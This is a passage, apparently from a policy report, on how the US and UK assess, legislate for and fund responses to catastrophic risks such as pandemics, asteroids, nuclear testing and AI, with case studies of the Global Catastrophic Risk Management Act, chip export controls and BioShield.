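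*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review written for the United Nations disaster office, calls the criteria behind Congress's list of hazards unclear. Congress offered those hazards only as examples and asked for a comprehensive list, but Willis and colleagues assessed only the ones it had named, which did not include solar storms.

The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, called the report well done and credited this partly to RAND's distance from political appointees. He thought ten years between assessments was far too long and recommended a new one every year or two, covering more hazards. He also stressed that the report does not identify climate change as an existential risk, quoting a passage in which Willis and colleagues said that no published study had suggested climate change could kill a quarter of the population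 in a single event. Willis and colleagues do support him on extinction, but a quarter of the population is a much higher threshold than the one in the Act, and they had rejected deaths as a sufficient measure of catastrophe. They also describe warming above 4°C as potentially catastrophic, though improbable.

### What has happened since

RAND's report carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy. Its recommendations included plans for the hazards with adequate evidence and a larger federal research programme to reduce uncertainty about the rest. FEMA does not appear to have published the annex or held the exercise that depends on it, though some of this planning could be secret. Legis1, a congressional news service, reported that one of FEMA's regular National Level Exercises began in April 2026. Such an exercise cannot meet the Act's requirement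 without a strategy to test. Legis1 also reported that the Congressional Research Service had found no formal federal system for tracking the lessons of these exercises.

FEMA's future is in doubt. On the fourth day of his second term, President Trump called for dissolving the agency in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). He also appointed a council to review it. A study of the council's proposed overhaul found that it would shift the burden to state and local agencies, according to CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*. In late September 2026, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum on the agency's scope. Gardner's *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (2026) said the memorandum essentially redefined the term "emergency management".

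Some members of Congress want to strengthen the agency instead. In September 2025 a House committee took up a bill that would raise FEMA to cabinet level. The bill was still awaiting action by the full House in February 2026, according to *Legislative Update MY26* (2026) from NEMA, the association of state emergency managers. If FEMA left the Department of Homeland Security, the Act's duties would presumably be split between two agencies. The Congressional Research Service says FEMA has reported staff shortages, too little disaster money and operational strain.

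None of these changes repeals the Act, but the proposals to rely more on the states conflict with its planning assumptions. States can reasonably take the lead after most floods and storms, but the annex is supposed to cover a disaster in which states can barely function. A state also cannot write the annex for the federal government.

### Britain's National Risk Register

The British government makes a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. According to the Cabinet Office's progress report *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the department responsible for each risk estimates its likelihood and impact, and panels of experts with independent chairs review the estimates. The same department leads the planning for that risk.

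The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how the register places its 95 risks on a grid of likelihood and impact, each scored from 1 to 5. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and a 5 means a chance above 25%. Officials assess likelihood over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences in areas such as human welfare, the economy and essential services. Officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, an unknown germ makes up to half the population ill. This scenario has the highest impact score and a 5–25% chance of occurring within five years.

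The grid works poorly for the risks that Congress had in mind. RAND's figure for supereruptions implies a chance of about 0.03% in five years, which would get the same likelihood score as an event a thousand times rarer. The top impact score has no upper limit, so a national emergency and the end of civilization can get the same score. In 2026 the register gave a nuclear miscalculation between other countries a lower impact score than a failure of the water supply. In *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, Boyd and Wilson (2021) suspect that national registers omit almost all of the risk, because so much of the expected harm comes from extreme cases. The register is meant for emergency planners and businesses, however. A hospital manager has little use for the probability of extinction, but can prepare for a long power cut whatever its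 cause.

COVID-19 exposed more ordinary mistakes. Researchers from Oxford and Cambridge told Parliament that the 2017 register had put the deaths from an emerging infectious disease at up to 100. The government had expected far more deaths from an influenza pandemic. In December 2021 a House of Lords committee on risk planning called the system "too inflexible to provide the protection our nation needs". It objected that the assessment was classified and that so few people outside central government could challenge it. The committee wanted ministers to publish everything that did not directly endanger national security, Parliament to debate the assessment every year, and a new chief risk officer to lead an office for preparedness.

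Ministers accepted part of this. The Cabinet Office (2023) gave the public register the same structure and method as the classified assessment and declassified more information than before. A Royal Academy of Engineering review, described in the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* (2023), also influenced that year's changes. The academy had advised the government to give impact and preparedness more weight than likelihood. Officials have since widened the pandemic scenario from influenza to all five routes of transmission and run the country's largest pandemic exercise. However, the full assessment remains secret, and in 2025 outside experts were still asking for a single senior official in charge of resilience.

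The UK government moved slow-building dangers into a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in July 2025. This answered a complaint that the register ignored long-term problems, but it also put AI in a category without likelihood and impact scores. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Security minister Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government treated AI as a chronic risk, and the July guide still classes it that way. Some effects of AI do build up gradually, but a loss of control could be sudden, in which case it would fit the register's definition of an acute risk.

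In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, a 2021 submission to the Cabinet Office, Maas, Cooke and colleagues asked officials to study how hazards combine with each other and with weaknesses in society, because several moderate shocks, such as to food supplies and international relations, could together cause a catastrophe. The 2026 register includes eight linked scenarios but still scores most risks individually.

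### Permanent bodies for long-term thinking

Some governments have created bodies that look further ahead than the period risk registers cover. Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and later made it permanent. Its members, all MPs, advise on bills with long-range effects and study science and technology policy. Once each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the future, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures is in the prime minister's office. Its staff practise horizon scanning, which means looking for early signs of change and working out several ways events could develop, without trying to predict which will happen.

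Recchia and Belfield, two Cambridge researchers, recommend the Singapore centre and the Finnish committee as examples, but they do not name a decision that either one changed. Good evidence would be hard to collect. If a minister drops a risky proposal after talking to the Singapore centre, there may be no public record of it. The Finnish committee works more openly, but it can only advise. Both have broad agendas, so even influence over education or energy policy would be weak evidence of their effect on catastrophic risk.

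Boyd and Wilson looked at foresight bodies in several countries and concluded that none could do everything needed to govern extreme risks. They proposed that New Zealand appoint a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, modelled on its existing commissioner for the environment. The commissioner would report to Parliament, work with a select committee, and have guaranteed funding and a legal duty to publish regular reports. The job would include estimating the likelihood and impact of each catastrophe and ranking the risks by how much expected harm the country could avoid, a comparison similar to the one RAND declined to make.

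Boyd and Wilson proposed a commissioner because other arrangements had failed. New Zealand had a national risk register, but it was secret and belonged to the prime minister's department, where political concerns could affect it. The government's chief science adviser had started a series of reports on risk, which stopped when his term ended and the government changed. Another government had left a public health advisory committee powerless even though the law required it to exist. A commissioner would be harder to abolish quietly, but they admit that ministers could still ignore the advice, as they sometimes do with the environment commissioner's.

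### When assessments change policy

British officials used their pandemic assessment before 2020, and they planned for influenza because that was the scenario they had. When one department must both assess a risk and prepare for it, the assessment can strongly influence policy, but any error in the scenario carries over into the plans. In the American assessment, by contrast, Willis and colleagues were careful about what they did not know, but no department has to change its plans in response to their findings, and the annex that was supposed to turn those findings into preparations has no due date.

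Boyd and Wilson argue that publishing a risk commits a government either to deal with it or to accept it openly. The evidence for this is limited. Britain's risk register had been public for more than a decade when COVID-19 arrived, and RAND's report is also public. Publication probably works better when someone has to answer questions about the gaps, which is why the Lords committee wanted an annual debate.

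Recent disasters seem to change assessments more reliably than argument does. The 2026 British register has new entries for digital failures, based on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and for cyber attacks on water systems, prompted by reports of real attacks. It also takes account of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Learning from events works reasonably well for hazards that recur on a modest scale, but governments cannot learn this way about an unprecedented catastrophe before it happens. Even a clear warning may not be enough to make them prepare. Scientists had called coronaviruses a "time bomb" after the SARS outbreak of 2003, yet New Zealand's pandemic plan still covered only influenza, and its officials had not considered closing the border.

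## How a proposal becomes law

When an assessment reveals a gap that existing powers cannot fill, someone has to persuade the legislature to pass a law. Members of the US Congress introduced roughly 15,000 bills and joint resolutions in 2021 and 2022, and a little over 2% of them became law. That share understates how many proposals become law, because a bill counts as a failure even when its text is enacted inside another bill, as happened with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act.

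### Where a bill can stop

After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee responsible for the subject. The House can send a bill to several committees at once, and bills on catastrophic risk often involve health, defence, energy and commerce. The committee's chair then decides whether to hold a hearing or a vote, and most bills get neither. House members can force a bill out of committee if 218 of them, a majority of the chamber, sign a petition, but this rarely works because members of the majority party would have to defy their own leaders.

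A bill that leaves committee needs time on the floor, which party leaders control. The Senate can take a week to end debate on one contested bill, so the majority leader has little reason to bring up a bill that might fail. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. Some proposals stall before they are introduced. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that same month that senators might not manage to introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the November election.

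The 60-vote threshold lets a Senate minority block most bills for any reason. In July 2026 Democrats blocked the Senate's version of the defence authorization because they objected to the war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Democrats won control of the Senate in November, but the threshold will still constrain them. They could hold 56 seats, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), and would then need four Republicans to end debate.

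The two chambers must also pass identical text. They can appoint a conference committee to settle their differences, but the leaders of the relevant committees often negotiate in private and put the result to both chambers as a new bill. Negotiators can drop a provision at this stage without a recorded vote.

Finally, the president can refuse to sign. In 2026 President Trump said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act, which would set stricter voter identification rules. Such a threat can delay a measure against catastrophic risk even if the president doesn't object to the measure itself.

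### Must-pass bills

Supporters of a small measure can avoid several of these obstacles by attaching it to a bill that legislators feel they must pass each year. The best-known example is the US National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year since 1961. The armed forces get their money from separate appropriations, but various military programmes and construction projects depend on the NDAA, and few members want to be blamed for ending that record.

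The annual defence bill now covers much besides defence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including ones on the State Department, water projects and forests.

The US Congress also attaches other measures to annual spending bills, because parts of the government shut down if those bills don't pass. The one passed in December 2022 created a White House office for pandemic preparedness.

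The armed services committees generally accept a provision from outside their field into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) only if the leaders of the committee responsible for it agree. That committee's chair can therefore still effectively block the measure, but once it is in the NDAA, it doesn't need its own floor time or its own 60 votes in the Senate. A president would also find it harder to stop, because he would have to veto the whole bill. When Trump vetoed the NDAA in December 2020, Congress overrode him.

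### How the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act passed

Senator Rob Portman, a Republican, introduced the Act as S. 4488 on 23 June 2022, with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Portman was the committee's senior Republican, and its Democratic chair, Gary Peters, was a cosponsor, so the two people best placed to stop the bill in committee already supported it.

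The bill changed considerably before it became law. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) shows that the committee replaced everything after the opening clause. The original would have made the president responsible for the assessment, supported by a new interagency committee, and given the president one year to produce a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs after a catastrophe. In the enacted law, the Secretary of Homeland Security leads the assessment, and the strategy has become an annex with no deadline.

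Losing the deadline probably did the most damage. Moving the duty from the president to a department made one official clearly responsible, but the Secretary of Homeland Security has much less power than the president to make other departments cooperate.

The committee formally reported S. 4488 on 13 December 2022. By then the House had passed an NDAA containing the measure, on 8 December, by 350 votes to 80. The Senate passed the same bill on 15 December by 83 to 11, and President Biden signed it on 23 December. Neither chamber voted on S. 4488 itself. As a separate bill, it would have needed floor time in both chambers within three weeks, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends.

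Passing the Act as part of a defence bill saved it, but may also have weakened it. Members could vote for the bill, which was thousands of pages long, without forming any opinion about global catastrophe. Few of them therefore had a stake in how the department carried out the Act, and Portman had retired by the time the department missed its first deadline.

### The chip export measures of 2026

Nobody lost money when Congress asked for a risk assessment. Restricting sales of AI chips to China is harder, because it costs large companies money and conflicts with the president's own trade policy. Members attached three such measures to the NDAA for fiscal year 2027:

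| Measure | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; gives Congress power over exports of advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Makes businesses track their chips, to combat smuggling |
| MATCH Act | Presses US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China |

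Members defend these measures mainly as protection for national security, and their effect on catastrophic risk is less direct. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that chip controls, together with better security at AI laboratories and other steps, could slow China enough to let democracies proceed more carefully. That benefit depends on the democracies slowing down, which none of the three measures requires.

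The House and Senate started from different bills. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that all three measures were about to go into the Senate's version, although the administration had recently relaxed controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. The Chinese embassy said the measures would disrupt global supply chains. House Republicans used their version to advance the SAVE America Act, a voting measure. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on 22 July, under a rule that would attach the act before the bill went to the Senate. The act is not among the nine divisions of the negotiated text.

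The chip measures could easily have dropped out of the defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a year earlier Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's bill. On 10 November 2026, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still described the chip measures' inclusion as only possible.

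By then a scandal had changed the politics. [Company]'s chief executive, [name], had an affair with a former executive of one of the company's customers, and US officials accused her of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and [name] told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information.

The Senate Banking Committee has jurisdiction over export controls, so the measures needed the approval of its chair, Tim Scott. He approved them in early December, shortly before leading a public hearing with Huang. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed. The bills had been in preparation for months, so the scandal did not produce them, but it seems to have made opposing them much more politically damaging.

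The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The act would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several important chipmaking tools that suppliers may now sell to China. McGuire added that the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Without that requirement, a company can rent computing power from a data centre abroad without importing hardware.

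As of 8 December 2026, the negotiated bill still needed a vote in each chamber and the president's signature. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote that week. If the bill does not become law before the new Congress convenes in January, supporters will have to reintroduce the measures.

### Oversight, and which committee does it

Congress can also influence policy without passing a law. Committees question officials and company executives at public hearings and can subpoena people who refuse to attend. Hearings also help members build support for bills. At a September 2026 hearing, Hawley called for new AI regulation and previewed a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

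A statute can require an agency to report on a subject, but Congress has few ways to punish a late or incomplete report. The Department of Homeland Security faced no obvious penalty for its late assessment of global catastrophic risk.

Audits are more thorough, because the auditors collect their own evidence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, can only recommend changes, but Congress can turn those recommendations into law. The 2027 defence bill has a section on carrying out the office's recommendations about technical data for the F-35 fighter.

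The Senate must also confirm many officials who manage catastrophic risks, including the head of FEMA and the head of the agency that builds nuclear warheads. Senators can demand documents or promises before they vote, but a nominee's promise has no legal force after confirmation. The national security adviser, who coordinates much of the White House's work on nuclear weapons, does not need Senate confirmation.

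The division of oversight among congressional committees affects policy because each committee tends to give work to the agencies it knows. A homeland security committee wrote S. 4488, and the resulting law treats human extinction largely as a problem of disaster planning. AI has no committee of its own, so no chair is responsible for AI issues that fit no existing committee. A bill about companies' liability would probably go to a judiciary committee, one about technical standards to a commerce committee, and one about weapons to an armed services committee.

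### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put American nuclear technology under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine members from each chamber, no more than five of them from the same party.

Most joint committees of Congress can only study a subject or manage an institution such as the Library of Congress. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy received all bills that mainly concerned atomic energy and could send its own bills to both chambers. It usually sent both the same text, and its members handled any remaining differences, so these bills avoided much of the usual negotiation between House and Senate. The Atomic Energy Commission also had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", which gave its eighteen members access to secrets that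 most of Congress never saw.

The committee's effect on nuclear risk was mixed. In 1949 its chair, Brien McMahon, urged President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. But in late 1960 a group of members toured NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with very few American guards to stop anyone using them. The committee's report helped persuade President Kennedy to order electronic locks for those weapons in 1962, though weapons scientists had already been working on such locks. This is still a good example of oversight reducing the danger of unauthorized nuclear use, and it required access to the bases and to secret information.

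The committee also worked to create a civilian nuclear industry. It drafted the 1954 law that allowed private companies to own reactors, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the companies' liability for an accident. Critics came to see it as a promoter of the industry it was supposed to oversee. Some members served for decades and shared the Commission's enthusiasm for reactors. Because the committee controlled nearly all of Congress's work on nuclear power, opponents had nowhere else in Congress to take their objections. The Commission had a similar conflict of interest, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

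The criticism is largely fair, though the committee did sometimes act on safety. In 1956 the Commission approved a reactor near Detroit despite doubts among its safety advisers. The committee responded with a provision in the 1957 law that made the Commission publish those advisers' reports on proposed reactors. Congress split up the Commission in 1974. In 1977 it abolished the joint committee and divided its work among several other committees.

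### Proposals for an AI committee

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, wants to revive this model. In December 2026 she called for a joint committee on AI with members from both parties and "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry" (Slotkin, 2026). Her other proposals that day included an immediate pause in developing advanced models (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also favours a joint committee, mainly because of the danger from AI systems that automate AI research.

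Other senators have proposed a committee in the Senate alone. Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper raised the idea in November, in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen during the contest for majority leader. The letter also presents the committee as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", which may not help the proposal win Republican support.

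Existing committee chairs have reason to object to a new committee with power over legislation, because it would take bills from theirs. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi proposed a House select committee on climate change. John Dingell, who chaired the committee responsible for energy, publicly opposed it, and Pelosi agreed that it would have no power to write legislation. Hickenlooper seems to have anticipated this objection, as the letter says the AI committee could "complement" the existing ones. A committee that only complements the others would be easier to create, but its proposals would still have to go through the chairs it was meant to speed up. Slotkin's version would avoid that weakness and would therefore probably meet more resistance.

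Even with the same powers, an AI committee would have a harder job than its predecessor. In 1946 the government controlled American nuclear technology, so Congress could learn most of what it needed from a single agency. Private companies build today's AI systems, so the committee would have to subpoena information from them, or Congress would have to pass a law requiring them to report it.

The committee would also be more likely to become a promoter of the industry, because the companies can spend money on elections. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative, wrote in a post quoted by Newsweek that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it". Changing the committee's members regularly and having a separate committee promote the industry would reduce this danger, but with some loss of expertise and speed.

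Representatives George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, are launching a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is a voluntary group of members that cannot issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor. But it does not need a committee chair's permission, and it can help members agree on a bill's text before they approach the committees.

### The parliamentary contrast

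A British government bill meets fewer independent obstacles than an American bill. The government normally has a majority on the Commons committee that examines it line by line, and no monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708. The permanent select committees that question ministers and publish reports do not decide which bills proceed. Unlike members of Congress, backbenchers, the members who hold no government or opposition post, could not attach chip controls to an unrelated defence bill, because the Commons requires amendments to fall within a bill's scope. Few of backbenchers' own bills become law if ministers oppose them.

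## How budgets raise or lower risk

A US agency with a new legal duty still needs money to carry it out, and Congress sets the amount for most programmes every year.

### From request to contract

A US agency starts work on its budget about eighteen months before the fiscal year, which begins on 1 October. It sends a request to the Office of Management and Budget, which adjusts it to fit the president's priorities. The president then sends Congress a single request for the whole government. The law sets a deadline in early February, but presidents often miss it. President Trump sent the request for 2027 on 3 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

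The president's budget request has no legal force. The House and Senate appropriations committees divide the agencies among twelve spending bills, and they can give an agency more than it asked for or nothing at all. If Congress has not finished by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which provides temporary funding (Congressional Research Service, *The Appropriations Process*). This normally keeps spending at last year's rate and rules out new projects, so a programme against a newly recognized danger may have to wait for months.

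Once a bill becomes law, the budget office releases the money in instalments, a step called apportionment. The agency then obligates the money by making a legal commitment such as a contract or a grant. The Treasury might not pay out the money until years later. If Congress provided the money for one year only, the agency cannot make new commitments with it after 30 September.

A spending law can fund an activity, underfund it, forbid it or attach conditions to it. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992), which paid for energy and water programmes in 1993, did three of these. It gave the Energy Department $4.8 billion, mostly to clean up after weapons production. It barred federal agencies from studying market prices for government hydropower. It set aside $5 million for a water project in Maine, on condition that Congress first authorized it. Underfunding is harder to find in the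 text of a law because it only means appropriating too little for the task.

Spending laws can also raise a risk. Since 2011, a rider known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from using its money to work directly with the Chinese government without special clearance. This makes it harder for the two countries to prepare a joint response to an approaching asteroid.

### The halt to nuclear tests

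The same 1992 law helped to end American nuclear testing. In October 1991 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had announced a one-year halt to Soviet tests, and his Russian successor, Boris Yeltsin, asked the United States to do the same. President George H. W. Bush resisted. The House then put a one-year halt into the energy and water bill, which paid for the tests, while the Senate Appropriations Committee preferred to let the president approve tests for safety. Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell offered a third version, which became section 507 of the law:

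| Period | Underground tests allowed |
|---|---|
| October 1992 to June 1993 | None |
| July 1993 to September 1996 | At most 5 in each reporting period and 15 in total |
| After 30 September 1996 | None, unless another country tests after that date |

In the middle period, the president had to send Congress a plan and wait 90 days before any test. Nearly all the tests had to involve warheads with newly installed safety features. The president could add one reliability test per period by certifying that it was vital to national security. The president could also let Britain, which used the Nevada site, carry out one test within the cap. The section applied to money from "this Act or any other Act", for 1993 or any later year, so it did not lapse with the spending bill that carried it, as many riders do.

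Bush signed the bill reluctantly. A veto would also have held up money for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state.

The law did not by itself require a permanent halt, and the Clinton administration could have carried out all 15 permitted tests. *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021), an official's recollection, says that in February 1993 no agency favoured extending the halt. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019), by the physicist von Hippel, says that the weapons laboratories then asked the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve 15 tests, three of them for Britain. She called a meeting to hear the arguments, and von Hippel attended as an outside expert. The laboratories proposed only one new safety feature, a less sensitive explosive for submarine missile warheads, which the Navy had already rejected. The laboratories also did not seem to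 have specific doubts about the reliability of any weapon. O'Leary advised against testing, and Clinton sided with her over the secretaries of defence and state.

China tested a nuclear weapon in October 1993, but the United States did not resume testing. Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999, but the United States has not tested since September 1992.

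Moniz (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary*, credits the law with prompting other countries to stop testing. The dates support this only in part. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, France had paused before the law passed, and China kept testing until 1996. Von Hippel gives much of the credit to protesters in Kazakhstan, who forced the main Soviet test site to close. The law probably had more effect inside the US government, where it required anyone who wanted a test to justify it against a strict standard and a deadline.

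Getting the laboratories to consent to a halt in nuclear testing was expensive. Von Hippel recalls one director telling O'Leary, in effect, that the laboratories could accept a halt if they got as much money for not testing as they had for testing. The White House then guaranteed the weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year, partly for computer simulations and laser experiments to replace the tests. By 2019 the programme was spending well above Cold War levels, despite having about 80% fewer operational weapons, though von Hippel does not attribute all of the growth to the work that replaced testing.

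Supporters of testing argued that a halt would itself be dangerous. In the Senate debate reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (1992), Senator Bennett Johnston listed 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons and said that most warheads lacked modern safety features. None of those accidents caused a nuclear explosion. Von Hippel explains that designers ensure that a detonation starting at a single point in a US warhead's chemical explosive cannot set off a nuclear one. The less sensitive explosive mainly lowers the chance that an accident scatters plutonium, which is worthwhile but has little to do with catastrophic risk.

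The legal ban on tests has since lapsed under its own terms, because India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. Presidents have continued the halt as policy. In late 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported that a pending defence bill would authorize new tests, but the words it quoted were from the 1992 exception. The real uncertainty came from Trump, who had suggested that autumn that the United States might test again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the government aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a president's decision.

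Two members of Congress from Nevada have proposed tighter rules on nuclear testing. Dina Titus's bill, summarized in congress.wiki's *RESTRAIN Act* (2025), would ban explosive tests and any funding for them. A foreign test would no longer allow a president to resume testing. Steven Horsford's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed in June 2026, would require congressional approval for tests.

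### An asteroid survey without money

In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* reports that NASA did so. In 2005 Congress asked NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but provided no money for the larger search. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier 2019) shows that NASA spent $3.7 million on the work in 2009, which was 0.02% of its budget and less than its headquarters staff spent on travel.

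Funding rose to $20 million in 2012 and $40 million in 2014. Dreier, who works for the space advocacy group The Planetary Society, attributes both increases to NASA's plans for astronauts. The agency first wanted to send people to an asteroid and later wanted to move a small one into orbit around the Moon, so it needed to find suitable targets. The White House had already settled its request for 2014 when a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013.

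By 2019 the budget was $157 million, of which $98 million went to DART, a spacecraft that deliberately hit a small asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit. Congress had started paying for DART before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier suspects it did so because the Maryland laboratory in charge had no other planetary mission lined up.

NASA missed the 2020 deadline. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* reports that 43% of the asteroids have been found and estimates that the search would take another 30 years at the current rate. NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, should speed up the search by detecting dark asteroids and those that approach from the direction of the Sun. NASA has set a development budget of $1.2 billion. It chose the mission in 2019 and expected to launch it in 2026, but a proposed cut of $130 million threatened a serious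 delay. The National Space Society's *Prominent Space Organizations Join in Support of NASA's NEO Surveyor Asteroid-Finder* opposed the cut. NASA's *NEO Surveyor* now gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date, and in October 2026 NASA (2026) announced that the telescope's sunshade was ready. If the telescope launches in September 2027 and the survey takes the planned ten years, NASA will meet the target set in 2005 about 17 years late.

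The delay has probably added very little to existential risk. An object 140 metres across can destroy a city, but objects large enough to threaten civilization are mostly in the size range that NASA had already searched. The 2005 law was also somewhat useful even without funding, because it set the target for NEO Surveyor.

### A promised market for vaccines

Few companies will develop an anthrax vaccine at their own expense, because in a normal year almost nobody would buy it. Project BioShield, which became law in July 2004, was meant to make the government a guaranteed customer. Congress had already set aside $5.6 billion for purchases over ten years, so a company paying for years of trials did not have to trust future Congresses to provide the money.

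The first large contract failed. In November 2004 the health department agreed to pay VaxGen, a small Californian company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had trouble keeping the vaccine stable and missed a deadline for starting a trial, so the department cancelled the contract in December 2006, having spent almost nothing and received no vaccine. The contract promised payment for a finished product, which did not help VaxGen when it ran into difficulties halfway through development.

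That same month Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which is now part of ASPR, to pay for this middle stage. It also allowed the milestone payments that BioShield contracts now include. Developers have since delivered treatments for anthrax, botulism and radiation sickness, as well as the smallpox vaccine JYNNEOS and the smallpox drug tecovirimat. The two smallpox products are fairly good evidence that a guaranteed purchase works, because smallpox no longer exists in nature and there was hardly any other market for them.

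Buying a product once doesn't keep it available. The smallpox vaccine JYNNEOS also protects against mpox, a related disease, but when mpox spread in 2022 the US stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses. Millions of earlier doses had expired.

The government used advance purchases on a much larger scale against COVID-19. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a vaccine based on messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a viral protein. The government would pay only if regulators authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Regulators authorized it that December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. This case is weaker evidence that guaranteed purchases work, because Pfizer could expect enormous sales anyway.

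In May 2025 the US health department cancelled awards to Moderna worth about $766 million for mRNA vaccines against pandemic influenza, and gave up the government's right to buy doses before a pandemic. In August it announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million, though it let a few late-stage contracts finish. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, and that the money would go to other kinds of vaccine.

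The protection mRNA vaccines gave against catching COVID-19 faded within months, but their protection against severe illness lasted longer and saved many lives. The stronger argument for mRNA in a pandemic is speed. Manufacturers can switch to a new virus by changing the genetic sequence, while the usual way of making influenza vaccine is to grow the virus in chicken eggs, which takes about six months and a huge supply of eggs. The cancellations therefore removed some protection against a fast-moving influenza pandemic. Other funders can replace part of what was lost. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, offered Moderna up to $54 million for a late-stage trial.

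The damage to the government's reputation as a customer may last longer. BioShield was designed to persuade companies that the government would still want a product years later. After 2025, a company has to consider that a new health secretary might reject its technology, so it may ask for more money in advance or decline to take part.

### What governments spend, and what the totals leave out

The table gives recent civilian spending on three hazards. The years differ because the programmes do not report in the same way.

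| Purpose | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic countermeasures | $2.8 billion (2025): BARDA $1,015 million, BioShield $825 million, stockpile $980 million | Spread over several health budgets |
| Asteroid defence | $138 million (2023): searches, NEO Surveyor and deflection | No separate line; mainly through the European Space Agency |
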